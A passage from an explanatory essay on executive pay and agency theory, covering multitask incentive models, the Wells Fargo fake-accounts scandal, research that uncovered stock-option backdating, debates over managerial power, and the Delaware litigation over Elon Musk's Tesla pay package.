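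b = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rv(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

If neither duty makes the other harder or easier, *C*₁₂ is zero. With *B*₁ equal to 1, the formula then reduces to the earlier model's formula for the manager's share, 1/(1 + *rcv*), with *C*₁₁ in place of *c*. Setting *rv* to 3 and the other quantities to 1 again gives a best rate of 0.25. If *C*₁₂ rises to 0.5, the best rate drops to about 0.15, because the bonus also leads her to neglect the other duty. If *C*₁₂ is −0.5, meaning that one duty makes the other easier, the best rate is about 0.46. The formula assumes that she does some of both duties.

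Holmström and Milgrom's main example is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the test covered. In the model, both sides can be right about what teachers would do, and the decision depends on how valuable the neglected lessons are. Contracts for commercial buildings often include a bonus for finishing on time, but contracts for remodelling a home rarely do, although delays are common and unpleasant. Holmström and Milgrom suggest that commercial buyers can specify and check quality and homeowners can't, so a homeowner who paid for speed would get rushed, poor work. A competing explanation they mention is that homeowners keep changing the design, which would void the clause.

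Instead of paying one manager a flat salary, the owner can hire one person to sell and another to look after customers, and pay a commission only to the first. He can also let the manager own the shop, so that the manager bears the loss when customers leave. Holmström and Milgrom use this to explain why fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 percent of their sales revenue, while the salaried managers of near-identical restaurants owned by the chains typically got no explicit bonus. These cases fit the theory, but they are a weak test of it because Holmström and Milgrom picked them as illustrations.

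### Kerr's folly and Goodhart's law

Managers and economists noticed the problem well before anyone modelled it. In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, a 1975 article that he later updated, the management scholar Steven Kerr (1995) describes an insurance company that judged the accuracy of its claims staff by counting complaints and returned cheques. Customers complained when the company paid too little and kept quiet when it paid too much, so new employees soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr blames such schemes partly on managers' fascination with simple, countable standards, which he thinks work only in highly predictable jobs.

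Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that an organisation often has to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a sensible way to get some of each. This is a fair answer where people will pursue the unrewarded goal out of habit or professional pride. It doesn't apply to the insurance company, which presumably didn't want to overpay.

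Also in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once monetary authorities rely on them for control. People now call this Goodhart's law and usually quote a broader version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Taken literally, the broader version is too strong, since piece rates did raise output at the car-glass company. The multitask model is more useful here because it predicts trouble when the target competes with something valuable that the principal cannot see.

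### Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo once aimed to have every customer hold eight of its products, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Wells Fargo to pay $3B to resolve probes into fake accounts*. Selling more products to existing customers, known as cross-selling, was also part of its pitch to investors. Branch employees had sales targets and earned extra pay for meeting them. The bank could count the accounts they opened much more easily than the customers who wanted one.

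In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced that Wells Fargo employees had secretly opened accounts to reach their targets. According to the CFPB (2016), the bank itself counted more than two million deposit and credit card accounts that customers may not have authorised. Fortune (2016) gives the split as roughly 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications. Employees temporarily moved customers' money into the new accounts so that the accounts would count towards their targets, and some invented PINs and email addresses. Customers paid fees on cards they had not asked for, and overdraft charges when the money was missing from their real accounts. The bank had to repay customers and pay penalties of 100 million dollars to the bureau, 35 million to another federal regulator and 50 million to the city and county of Los Angeles.

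In February 2020, Wells Fargo agreed to a larger settlement of 3 billion dollars. The Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* blames years of pressure on employees to meet unrealistic sales goals, which led thousands of them to provide millions of accounts or products under false pretences or without consent. The law firm Paul, Weiss told its clients that the bank admitted to creating false records and to identity theft, under an agreement that suspended prosecution for three years.

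Most of the people who opened these accounts were branch staff, not the executives that agency theory usually discusses. One employee wrote to senior executives in 2010 that staff would lose their jobs if they missed the required numbers, according to The Nation Thailand's *Wells Fargo reaches $3 billion settlement with DOJ, SEC over fake-accounts scandal*. Between 2011 and 2015 the bank dismissed more than 5,300 people over sales practices. Keeping a job by meeting a quota works like a very large lump-sum bonus paid at the threshold, and flattening the cash bonus would not have removed that incentive.

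The executives knew of the practices as early as 2002 and let them continue, according to Courthouse News, which cites the agreed statement of facts. About 500 million dollars of the settlement went to the SEC, which had accused the bank of misleading investors about cross-selling. Branch staff were gaming the bank's targets, and the bank presented the results to shareholders as evidence of success.

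### Does stock pay avoid the problem?

Jensen thought that stock pay caused few gaming problems, because its value follows the share price in a nearly straight line and nobody resets it each year. This holds for an executive who keeps her shares for a long time, since a share has no quota and she gains nothing by moving profit from December to January. An executive who plans to sell next spring can gain by moving profit, because the share price depends on the profit she reports. The payoff from options also bends at the exercise price.

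Researchers have disagreed about how much this matters. In 2006 Daniel Bergstresser and Thomas Philippon found that companies used accruals more aggressively when the chief executive's pay depended more on stock and options, and that chief executives exercised unusually large numbers of options in years when accruals were high. The same year Natasha Burns and Simi Kedia found that companies were more likely to misreport their accounts when the chief executive's options were more sensitive to the share price, but they found no such effect for shares, bonuses or long-term incentive plans.

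Other studies found no such link. Merle Erickson, Michelle Hanlon and Edward Maydew, also in 2006, compared companies that the SEC had accused of accounting fraud with companies it had not, and found no consistent relationship between fraud and executives' stock incentives. In 2010 Christopher Armstrong, Alan Jagolinzer and David Larcker matched chief executives who worked in similar circumstances but had different amounts of stock. Those with more stock were no more likely to run companies with accounting irregularities, and on some measures were less likely.

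Some of the studies measure high accruals, which are common and often legal, while others measure fraud cases, which are rare and include only the companies that got caught. Companies also choose how much stock to grant, and fast-growing ones tend both to grant more and to have accounts that are harder to judge. The matched comparison deals with this best, though only for differences the researchers could observe. On balance, the case against options is stronger than the case against shares, as the shapes of their payoffs would suggest. The suspicion in these studies is that executives inflated the share price, but a lower exercise price also makes an option more valuable, and some companies obtained one by backdating the grant.

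## What was option backdating, and how was it discovered?

Companies usually set an option's exercise price at the market price of the share on the day of the grant. Suppose a board decides to grant its chief executive a million options when the share price is 30 dollars. If the exercise price is 30, she gains nothing unless the share price rises. But if the company's records date the grant three weeks earlier, when the share price was 20 dollars, her exercise price is 20 and she starts with a paper gain of 10 million dollars.

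The board could have given her the 10 million openly, in cash, in extra options or by setting the exercise price at 20. Lie (2004), in *On the timing of CEO stock option awards*, asked a pay consultant why companies might avoid doing this. The consultant replied that past awards and industry habit often fix the number of options, and that the shareholder-approved plan limits it. Shareholders also dislike selling stock to executives at a discount, and an open discount reduces reported profit.

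### Why did the date matter?

The accounting rule of 1972 counted only the discount on the day of the grant as an expense, so an honest grant at 30 dollars cost nothing, while an openly discounted grant at 20 dollars cost 10 million. The backdated grant was really discounted, but the company reported it as if it were not. In June 2003 the SEC accused the software company Peregrine Systems of doing this. According to the complaint, the person who ran the option plan looked back over the weeks between quarterly board meetings, found the day with the lowest share price and declared it the grant date. The SEC put the unrecorded expense at about 90 million dollars.

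The tax effects are less obvious. When an executive exercises ordinary options, she pays income tax on her gain and the company deducts the same amount. Backdating adds 10 million to the gain in the example. If both are taxed at 35 percent, she pays 3.5 million more and the company pays 3.5 million less, so the effects cancel out. But Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, point out that an option already in profit on the day of the grant is not entirely performance pay. At least part of its value therefore counted towards section 162(m)'s million-dollar deduction limit, and a company that hid the discount could deduct more than the law allowed.

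Backdating also misled shareholders. The option plans they voted on generally said that the exercise price would be the market price on the grant date, which implied that executives would gain only if the share price rose after that date. Outsiders had little chance of noticing because, before August 2002, an executive could often wait until 45 days after the end of the company's fiscal year to report a grant to the SEC. A grant made in January 2001 might not be disclosed until February 2002.

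A company could lawfully backdate options if its plan allowed the lower price, it recorded the discount as an expense, it paid the right tax and it told shareholders the truth. Lie found that the standard plan documents did not forbid dating a grant before the decision to make it, and one expert told him of options that a company had promised in an employment agreement and formally granted later. The SEC treated backdating as fraud when the company left the discount out of its expenses. Some companies seem to have been unsure what was legal. The chip maker Micrel sued its former auditor, Deloitte, in 2003, alleging that Deloitte had approved a plan to price employees' options at the lowest point in the 30 days after each grant.

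### Suspiciously good timing

The research that led to the discovery of backdating began as a study of whether chief executives influence their own pay. In *Good Timing*, Yermack (1997) examined 620 option awards to chief executives of Fortune 500 companies between 1992 and 1994. Over the 50 trading days after an award, the companies' shares beat the market by more than 2 percent on average. A working-paper version (Yermack, 1995) had noted that the awards stayed secret for many months, so investors could not have been reacting to them.

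Yermack concluded that chief executives received options shortly before good news about their companies, a practice now called spring-loading. In 2000 David Aboody and Ron Kasznik studied 2,039 awards that appeared to follow a fixed yearly schedule, so nobody could choose the date to suit the price. The shares still did almost 2 percent better than expected over the 30 days after the awards. Aboody and Kasznik inferred that executives timed the news rather than the awards, for example by holding back a good announcement until they had their options.

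Both explanations assumed that the recorded grant dates were genuine and that executives knew something about the future. Lie proposed instead that some dates were chosen in hindsight, which required no such knowledge. Suppose a share closes at 27, 23, 20, 26 and 30 dollars on five successive days, and on the fifth day the company records the third as its grant date. The records will then show a price that fell until the grant and rose straight after it, although nobody predicted the rise.

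Lie collected data on 5,977 option awards to chief executives between 1992 and 2002. Companies did not have to publish the award dates, so he inferred them from the options' expiry dates and checked which day's closing price matched the exercise price. He could identify 1,668 awards as unscheduled. On average, their companies' shares did 3 percent worse than expected over the 30 trading days before the award, then 2 percent better over the next ten days and almost another 2 percent better over the twenty after that. This pattern was faint in 1992–94 and strong in 1999–2002. It was much weaker around scheduled awards.

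These figures alone could reflect extremely good foresight. To test that, Lie looked separately at the part of each share's return that a standard model predicts from movements in the wider market, which an event study subtracts. A chief executive might know about a new contract that will lift her own company's shares, but she is unlikely to know what the whole market will do next week.

For each award, he also drew five random dates for the same company. Compared with these dates, real grants tended to come after weak market-driven returns and before strong ones, especially in the two days before and after the grant. If a board had only waited for the market to fall before granting options, that would explain the weak returns beforehand but not the strong ones afterward.

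Lie acknowledged that his evidence had limits. When he tested each year from 1994 to 2002 separately, the market-driven rise in the two days after unscheduled awards was statistically clear only in 2001, though it had the expected sign in eight of the nine years. Insiders have also shown some ability to forecast the market over long periods, and he could not rule out that they could do so over a few days. And a pattern across thousands of awards could not show which companies had backdated.

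### The two-day rule

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, made a better test possible. From 29 August of that year, executives had to report option grants to the SEC within two business days, and the SEC made the reports public a day later.

Backdating requires a delay in reporting, because nobody can pick the lowest price of the past month if the report was due four weeks ago. Spring-loading doesn't, since an executive who expects good news can take her options today and report them tomorrow, and neither does timing the release of news. The price pattern should therefore have survived the rule if it came from foresight, and mostly vanished if it came from backdating.

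Heron and Lie compared unscheduled grants at large companies before and after the change. Between January 2000 and August 2002, shares did 5.6 percent worse than expected in the 30 trading days before a grant and 3.7 percent better in the 30 days after. From then until November 2004, both gaps were about 1 percent. The average excess return on the first day after a grant fell from 1.26 to 0.27 percent.

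Heron and Lie sorted 3,735 grants made under the new rule by how long executives took to report them. Executives might have become more careful about everything after Enron, but that would not explain the results. The table gives average excess returns in percent.

| Trading days between grant and report | Grants | 30 days up to the grant | 30 days after the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or less | 670 | −0.35 | 0.27 |
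| Two | 1,857 | −1.18 | 1.85 |
| Three | 546 | −1.81 | 2.57 |
| More than three | 663 | −3.14 | 7.31 |

Neither figure in the first row differs significantly from zero. About a fifth of the grants broke the two-day rule, and the pattern was strongest among the latest reports.

Executives chose when to report, so the groups in each row may differ in other ways. Late reports came more often from small, young companies, whose share prices tend to swing more, and this may have exaggerated the result in the last row. Spring-loading is a less likely explanation for the difference between rows, because executives who reported promptly could still do it. Together with the sudden drop in 2002, the comparison is strong evidence that most of the earlier pattern came from backdating.

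### How common was it?

Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, used the price pattern to estimate how many grants were backdated. For 39,888 grants to top executives at 7,774 companies between 1996 and 2005, they compared the stock's return in the 20 trading days after the grant with its return in the 20 trading days before.

If nobody manipulated the dates, the later return should be the lower of the two about half the time. Suppose instead that a fraction *p* of grants is manipulated and that the later return is always higher for those. The honest grants still split evenly, so the fraction of all grants with a lower return afterwards is

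q = (1 − p)/2, which gives p = 1 − 2q.

In the sample, the later return was higher for 57 percent of grants. This makes *q* about 0.43 and *p* about 0.14 (13.6 percent before rounding). As a check, Heron and Lie replaced the grant dates with random dates for the same companies. The later return was then higher 48 percent of the time, so the assumption of an even split is slightly cautious.

| Grants | Estimated share manipulated |
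|---|---|
| All grants | 13.6% |
| Unscheduled, exercise price equal to the market price | 18.9% |
| The same, before 29 August 2002 | 23.0% |
| The same, after that date | 10.0% |
| After that date, reported on time | 7.0% |
| After that date, reported late | 19.9% |

Before the two-day rule, the estimate was 32.0 percent for technology companies and 20.1 percent for others. Heron and Lie applied the method to each company's average and estimated that 29.2 percent of the companies had manipulated at least one grant to a top executive.

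The method counts anything that makes shares do better after a grant than before it, including spring-loading and granting options after the price falls. To estimate how much these practices might contribute, Heron and Lie looked at grants reported within a day, which the executives could hardly have backdated. Their estimate for those grants was 0.3 percent.

Some timing of grants may have continued after the 2002 act. *Stock Option Grants*, a later study, found that shares rose abnormally in the 30 days after grants to executives, by 6 percent before the act, 2.4 percent after it and 1.2 percent once the SEC had tightened its rules on disclosing pay in 2006. Booth (2010), in *Malfeasance, Misappropriation, Manipulation—or Not?*, proposes that companies announce each grant before the price is set, for instance by saying that they will award a certain number of options at the closing price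 five days later. That would make backdating impossible. It would also weaken spring-loading, because investors could treat the announcement as a hint of good news and bid up the price before it is set.

*Lucky CEOs* (2006), by Lucian Bebchuk, Yaniv Grinstein and Urs Peyer, measured the problem differently, by counting "lucky" grants, those made on the day of the month with the lowest share price. The sample was 19,036 grants at about 6,000 companies, according to The D&O Diary's *options backdating web notes* (2006). The paper estimated that about 1,150 of the lucky grants came from deliberate timing and that 12 percent of companies had made at least one. That share is well below 29.2 percent, partly because the count leaves out companies that picked the second-lowest price to avoid attention. Lucky grants were most likely at companies where independent directors were not a majority of the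 board, and a chief executive who had one lucky grant tended to have others.

### Did directors benefit too?

Many of the outside directors who were supposed to set executives' pay on shareholders' behalf also received options. Bebchuk, Grinstein and Peyer, in *Lucky Directors*, found that when companies granted options to outside directors between 1996 and 2005, they did so on a day with the month's lowest share price 9 percent of the time. A month has about 21 trading days, so a date picked at random would have the lowest price roughly 5 percent of the time, or slightly more if several days tie.

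Bebchuk and colleagues attributed about 800 of these occasions to deliberate timing, involving about 1,400 outside directors at about 460 companies. They concluded that much of this timing was backdating and not only spring-loading. Directors also tended to be lucky at companies where executives were lucky.

This link could have arisen without any bargain between the two groups, because a company that backdates a grant made to both at once gives both the same false date. Bebchuk, Grinstein and Peyer (2010), in *Lucky CEOs and Lucky Directors*, argue that companies chose the dates deliberately rather than by routine. But Heron and Lie's 2009 study found that, other things being equal, manipulation was no more likely when outside directors were among the recipients. The evidence that some directors profited is fairly good, but it is much less clear whether their own options made them more willing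 to let executives backdate.

### From the journals to the courts

The SEC had found backdating at Peregrine before Lie's paper appeared. In November 2004 it began an inquiry into another software company, Mercury Interactive, where investigators eventually identified 49 backdated grants. The wider public heard about the practice in March 2006, when Charles Forelle and James Bandler of the *Wall Street Journal* published "The Perfect Payday". Lie had thought it hard, if not impossible, to prove backdating in an individual case. The reporters came closer to proof by calculating how likely it was that all of one executive's grants would fall on such good dates by chance. For Jeffrey Rich, who had headed Affiliated Computer Services, the odds were about one in 300 billion. Some long odds were to be expected because the reporters had picked the most striking cases, but not odds this long. However,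 the calculation could not distinguish backdating from spring-loading.

By July 2006, the backdating investigation was the biggest American inquiry into corporate wrongdoing since the one into improper mutual fund trading three years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probe Into Stock Options May Widen*. By March 2007, 257 companies had announced internal reviews or were under federal investigation. If Heron and Lie's estimate is right, about 2,270 of the companies in their sample had manipulated grants, so most of them probably escaped scrutiny.

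The largest settlement involved the health insurer UnitedHealth. Its former chief executive, William McGuire, agreed in December 2007 to give up money and options worth about 468 million dollars, without admitting or denying the SEC's accusations. He never faced criminal charges. In Canada, Jim Balsillie and Mike Lazaridis, who ran the maker of the BlackBerry, agreed in February 2009 to pay 77 million dollars to settle backdating charges by the Ontario Securities Commission, according to Benefits Canada.

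Criminal cases were harder, because prosecutors had to prove that a particular person had meant to deceive. A jury convicted Gregory Reyes, the former chief executive of the data-networking company Brocade, in August 2007. An appeals court overturned the verdict in 2009 because a prosecutor had made a false claim to the jury about what Brocade's finance staff knew. A second jury convicted him in 2010, and he received 18 months in prison and a $15 million fine. Jacob "Kobi" Alexander, the founder of the software company Comverse, left for Namibia in 2006. He returned in 2016, pleaded guilty to securities fraud and received 30 months in prison.

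Other prosecutions failed. In December 2009 a federal judge dismissed the backdating charges against Henry Nicholas, a founder of the chip maker Broadcom, and its former finance chief, William Ruehle, after finding that prosecutors had improperly interfered with witnesses. Prosecutors also alleged that Kent Roberts, the chief lawyer at the security-software company McAfee, had helped change the date of one of his own grants from 14 February to 14 April 2000, which cut the exercise price from $29.62 to $19.75. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2008.

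### Paying for a rise that had already happened

Booth defends options by arguing that a chief executive gains only if, and to the extent that, shareholders gain. The table shows how backdating affects this argument. It starts on the day of the decision, when the share price is 30 dollars, and gives the value of a million options if she exercises them at various later prices.

| Later share price | Shareholder's gain per share | Value of honest options (exercise price 30) | Value of backdated options (exercise price 20) |
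|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −15 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | −5 | 0 | 5 million |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 10 million |
| 40 | 10 | 10 million | 20 million |

If the share price doesn't change, she collects 10 million dollars for a rise that took place before the board made its decision. If it reaches 40 dollars, half of her gain comes from that earlier rise, which nothing she does after receiving the options can affect.

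Backdating can strengthen an incentive in some cases. If the share falls from 30 to 25, her backdated options lose 5 million dollars in value, while honest options would bring her nothing if exercised at either price. Within that range, her payoff follows the shareholders' more closely than with an honest grant. A board could have sensible reasons to grant options at 20 openly, but shareholders could then have asked what they were getting for the 10 million and whether it replaced some of her other pay. In their 2010 study, Bebchuk and colleagues found no sign that lucky grants replaced other pay. Chief executives who received them also received more pay from other sources. In his *Written Testimony* to Congress, Bebchuk (2007) treated backdating as a sign that companies had problems with how they set pay, in keeping with his view that executives have too much power over it.

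The effect is worse if an executive expects the backdating. Suppose she knows her company will date her next grant to the lowest price of the quarter. If the share stays at 30, a million new options give her no built-in gain. If it drops to 20 and climbs back to 30, they give her a built-in gain of 10 million dollars, so she benefits from a temporary fall that leaves shareholders where they began. None of these studies shows that executives made their share prices swing on purpose. But before the two-day rule, Heron and Lie estimated that companies with the most volatile shares had manipulated 29.0 percent of their unscheduled grants at the market price, against 13.6 percent at companies with the least volatile.

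## Does the record count against paying for alignment?

Bebchuk's testimony on backdating drew on a broader theory he had developed with another law professor, Jesse Fried. In *Pay without Performance* (2004), they argue that the chief executives of large American companies in effect set their own pay, through boards that ought to bargain with them. In their view, talk of aligned interests helps executives do this, because a board can present almost any large payment as an incentive.

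### Who bargains with the chief executive?

Suppose a director owns 0.005 percent of a company's shares and earns 200,000 dollars a year from her seat. If the board overpays the chief executive by 10 million dollars, her shares lose 500 dollars. If she makes trouble, she may lose the seat, because chief executives have had considerable influence over nominations. Directors in this position will approve generous pay until it embarrasses them in front of investors and the press. Bebchuk and Fried call this limit the outrage constraint, and they call the use of pay that is hard to see or easy to justify "camouflage". Their theory explains why boards gave options that paid out whenever the whole market rose, generous pensions that the published tables left out, and parting gifts to executives who had failed, and it also fits backdating.

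John Core, Wayne Guay and Randall Thomas reviewed the book in *Is U.S. CEO Compensation Inefficient Pay without Performance?* (2005) and replied that a powerful executive can still have a good contract. An executive who can demand an extra 10 million dollars has no reason to want bad incentives too, because she does best if the company thrives. Her wealth also moves strongly with the share price once the stock and options she already holds are counted, as Hall and Liebman had found.

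In 2002 Murphy raised another difficulty for Bebchuk and Fried's theory. Chief executives hired from outside have no influence over the board that hires them, yet they earn more than insiders. Boards also became more independent during the 1990s, while average pay quadrupled. Bebchuk and Fried can answer that outsiders need compensation for the jobs they leave, and that independent directors may still defer to the chief executive they work with, but the second answer makes the theory hard to refute.

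Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier offered a rival explanation in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008). If larger companies gain more from a slightly better chief executive, competition for talent should raise pay as companies grow. They calculated that the sixfold rise in pay between 1980 and 2003 matched a sixfold rise in the market value of large companies. But Carola Frydman and Raven Saks later found that pay had hardly followed company size from the 1940s to the mid-1970s, so competition for talent can't fully explain executive pay.

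Core, a critic of the managerial power theory, produced some of the best evidence for a modest version of it. With Robert Holthausen and David Larcker, he found in 1999 that chief executives earned more where boards and owners were weaker, after allowing for company size, risk and other economic factors. Companies with this extra pay also tended to have worse results in later years. The study suggests that power raises pay, but it offers little evidence on whether stock is a good way to deliver that pay.

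### Are executives paid for luck?

Holmström's 1979 theorem implies that a board should remove luck from pay when it can measure that luck. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested this in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001). No American oil company controls the world price of oil, so they first estimated how much of each company's performance the oil price explained, and then measured how pay responded to that part alone. They did the same with exchange rates, for industries that compete with imports, and with the average performance of a company's industry. Pay rose as much for a dollar gained through luck as for any other dollar.

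Stronger oversight reduced pay for luck, which fell by roughly a quarter to a third with each additional large shareholder on the board.

Oyer suggested in 2004 that pay for luck may help companies keep people. When the oil price is high, rival oil companies offer more, so a contract that rises with the oil price saves the board from renegotiating every year. If so, pay should also fall when luck is bad. Gerald Garvey and Todd Milbourn (2006) found that executives lost 25 to 45 percent less from bad luck than they gained from good luck, which looks more like skimming. That result is in doubt, because Naveen Daniel, Yuanzhi Li and Lalitha Naveen reported no such asymmetry in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck* (2020). The finding about large shareholders is harder to explain by retention, since competitors bid for an executive regardless of who sits on her board.

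### Options, risk and copying

Boards choose how many options to grant, so it is hard to learn what options do by comparing companies that grant many with companies that grant few. In *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* (2017), Kelly Shue and Richard Townsend used the fact that many companies fix grants for several years at a time. When a new cycle begins, the number of options often jumps, on a date the company set years earlier. A 10 percent increase in new options raised the volatility of the company's shares by 2.8 to 4.2 percent, mostly because the company borrowed more. This is what Jensen and Meckling's poker player would do. The study shows that options change behaviour, but not whether shareholders wanted the extra risk.

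From 2005, accounting rules required American companies to count options as an expense, which ended the advantage that Hall and Murphy had blamed for the boom. Rachel Hayes, Michael Lemmon and Mingming Qiu (2012) found that companies then cut their option grants sharply, and most where the accounting cost was highest. The new rule didn't change any company's cash flow, so a board that had chosen options for their effect on the chief executive would have had little reason to drop them. Hayes and colleagues found little sign that companies took less risk after the cuts, which seems to contradict Shue and Townsend. But the jumps in option grants that Shue and Townsend studied came at different companies in different years, while the accounting rule affected every company at once, so their estimate deserves more weight on that point.

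Companies replaced many of the options with shares that executives receive only if they meet targets. About 20 percent of large American companies used these awards in 1998, and 70 percent did in 2012. In a 2025 study of "one-size-fits-all" pay, Felipe Cabezon found that companies have grown more alike in how they divide pay among salary, bonus, stock and options, and linked this to pressure from large investors and the firms that advise them on how to vote.

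Companies copy a standard pay plan, which fits badly with the view that contracts are mostly efficient. In the linear model, the best share depends on how risky the business is and how much the manager dislikes risk, so a drug developer and a water company should not pay alike. The copying also fits badly with the idea that each chief executive extracts what she can. A board that copies the standard plan avoids a quarrel with its investors and may save money, because a familiar plan is cheaper to design and explain. Some of what companies copied may also have been good practice.

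### How Jensen changed his mind

In *Remuneration* (2004), Jensen, Murphy and Eric Wruck said that pay can reduce agency costs but can also add substantially to them if boards manage it badly. They criticised boards for treating options as free and for letting executives sell their stock early. They preferred options whose exercise price rose each year by the return shareholders could expect elsewhere on an equally risky investment, less any dividend. With a required return of 8 percent and no dividend, an exercise price of 30 dollars becomes 32.40 after a year and about 35 after two, so an executive gains nothing if the stock only earns the required return.

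That is still a repair to the design. *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* (Jensen, 2005) is more troubling for the original argument. Jensen calls a company's stock overvalued when its managers could not, except by luck, produce the results that would justify the price.

Suppose a company is worth 30 dollars a share but trades at 70, and its chief executive has a million shares that she can sell in two years. If she tells investors the truth, her shares are worth 30 million dollars. If she spends 5 dollars a share on showy acquisitions that keep the price at 70 until she sells, she collects 70 million. The price then drops to 25. Anyone who held throughout loses 5 dollars of real value per share, and anyone who bought at 70 loses 45.

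Her payoff moved exactly with the share price throughout. The scheme failed because the share price had risen above the company's value, and paying her more stock would have made it worse. A takeover might help at a badly run company with a low share price, but it wouldn't help here because nobody profits from buying a company for more than it is worth.

Jensen's example was Enron, which he thought was worth about 30 billion dollars when the market valued it at 70 billion. In his view, its managers destroyed a viable business trying to justify the higher valuation. He also cited research by Sara Moeller, Frederik Schlingemann and René Stulz, who found that shareholders of acquiring companies lost 240 billion dollars around acquisition announcements from 1998 to 2001, compared with 7 billion in all of the 1980s.

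The usual remedy, which Edmans favours, is to make executives hold their stock for longer. If the chief executive in the example has to wait five years, her shares will be worth 25 dollars if she lies and 30 if she is honest. That works if she expects the price to fall before she can sell. It doesn't help if the current shareholders also hope to sell at 70. Patrick Bolton, José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong showed in 2006 that such shareholders may deliberately choose a contract that rewards short-term price rises, at the expense of whoever buys from them.

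### Did the theory itself do harm?

In *The Misapplication of Mr. Michael Jensen* (2010), the sociologists Frank Dobbin and Jiwook Jung blame agency theory for much of the 2008 financial crisis. Jensen and his colleagues had recommended that companies give executives large rewards for success, but also that executives own stock that could fall and that boards watch them closely. According to Dobbin and Jung, companies adopted the parts that executives and fund managers liked, such as options and more debt, and neglected the parts that would have restrained them, so risk increased.

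Jensen's defenders can say that he shouldn't be blamed for the results when companies followed only part of his advice. But the boards and executives who had to carry it out had interests of their own. Hurwicz's question of whether the people in charge would gain by breaking the rules therefore applies to the advice itself. A pay reform that works only if the people who benefit from it don't bend its rules is not incentive compatible.

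Evidence from the crisis gives Dobbin and Jung partial support. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) studied nearly a hundred large banks. Those whose chief executives were most closely tied to shareholders before the crisis did no better during it, and by some measures did worse. But banks that gave a larger share of pay in options did not do worse, and executives had mostly kept their shares and lost a great deal, so it is hard to argue that they knowingly gambled with other people's money. Still, bankers could lose a fortune in the crash and come out well ahead. Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns had already taken out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and stock sales since 2000, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion.

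Roger Martin, a former dean of a business school in Toronto, objects to stock pay in principle. *Fixing the Game* (2011) compares a share price to the betting odds on a football match. Both reflect what people expect, so a chief executive can raise the share price only by beating expectations, which nobody can do for ever. Martin notes that American football bans players from betting on games, whereas stock pay gives executives a bet on their own company. He also observes that shareholders in large American companies earned a real return of roughly 7.5 percent a year from 1933 to 1976 and about 6 percent from 1977 to 2008, after agency theory had arrived. That comparison is weak because it begins near the bottom of the Depression and ends in a crash.

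His point about expectations is stronger, but it applies mainly to people who sell. If an executive keeps her shares for ten years, their value eventually depends on the company's results. Ulf von Lilienfeld-Toal and Stefan Ruenzi (2014) found that companies whose chief executives owned a lot of stock beat the market by 4 to 10 percent a year, though those executives may have kept shares in companies they knew to be good. Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal (2017) dealt with this problem better by comparing companies where shareholder proposals for more long-term pay narrowly passed with companies where they narrowly failed, since the outcome of such a close vote is close to chance. Companies where the proposals passed rose in value and later had better operating results.

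The record counts heavily against paying executives in options or in stock they can soon sell. The evidence on stock they must keep is thinner but mostly favourable. That evidence concerns gains to shareholders and doesn't settle whether lenders, employees or customers gain too.

### Elon Musk's 219 dollars in every 1,000

In early 2018 the carmaker Tesla was worth about 60 billion dollars, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, owned 21.9 percent of it. On Jensen and Murphy's scale, he gained 219 dollars for every 1,000 that shareholders gained, against 3.25 for the typical executive in their study. The board then offered him options on more shares, in twelve tranches of 1 percent of the company each, as Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues (2025) set out in *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's 2018 Pay Package*. For him to earn them all, Tesla had to reach a market value of 650 billion dollars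 and meet operating targets.

Courts usually defer to boards on pay. But when Richard Tornetta, who owned nine shares, sued over Musk's pay plan, the Delaware Court of Chancery found that Musk controlled Tesla for the purposes of the deal. Musk therefore had to prove that the plan was entirely fair, and in 2024 the court held that he had failed, according to a summary by the law firm Morris James (2026). The judge, Kathaleen McCormick, also found that the directors had conflicts of interest and that shareholders had approved the plan without knowing key facts.

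Tesla's side argued that the plan aligned Musk's interests with those of shareholders. McCormick replied that his existing stake already did, since he stood to gain more than 10 billion dollars from each 50 billion added to Tesla's value, even without new options. In her view, the board never asked whether Tesla needed the plan to keep Musk and reach its goals, and Musk had no intention of leaving.

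The best defence of the plan is the multitasking argument. Musk also ran the rocket company SpaceX, in which he held a large stake, so how he divided his time would depend on how well Tesla rewarded each hour compared with SpaceX. On this argument, even a 22 percent owner might need more incentive. The full plan would have raised his share to about 28 percent. But it did not require him to spend any particular amount of time at Tesla, which would have been a more direct way to get more of his time.

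Tesla met all the milestones by early 2023, but that does not show that the plan caused the growth. Musk would have had a powerful reason to pursue growth anyway, and nobody can observe how Tesla would have done without the plan.

On 19 December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored the options. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk's Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) explains that the court chose the narrowest available ground, that cancelling the whole plan was the wrong remedy, and left open whether the plan had been fair. The justices had "varying views" on whether Musk and the directors were liable, but they said cancellation would leave Musk "uncompensated for his time and efforts" over six years. This implies that the gains on the shares he already owned did not count as pay for the work, which is close to the opposite of McCormick's reasoning. But the court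 did not say she was wrong about his incentives, so whether a large owner needs more stock to be aligned remains undecided in Delaware.

By then the options were worth about $139 billion, according to Dawn's *US court restores Elon Musk's Tesla pay package*, and shareholders had approved a far larger award in November 2025.

| | 2018 grant | 2025 award |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Options on about 304 million shares | About 423.7 million restricted shares |
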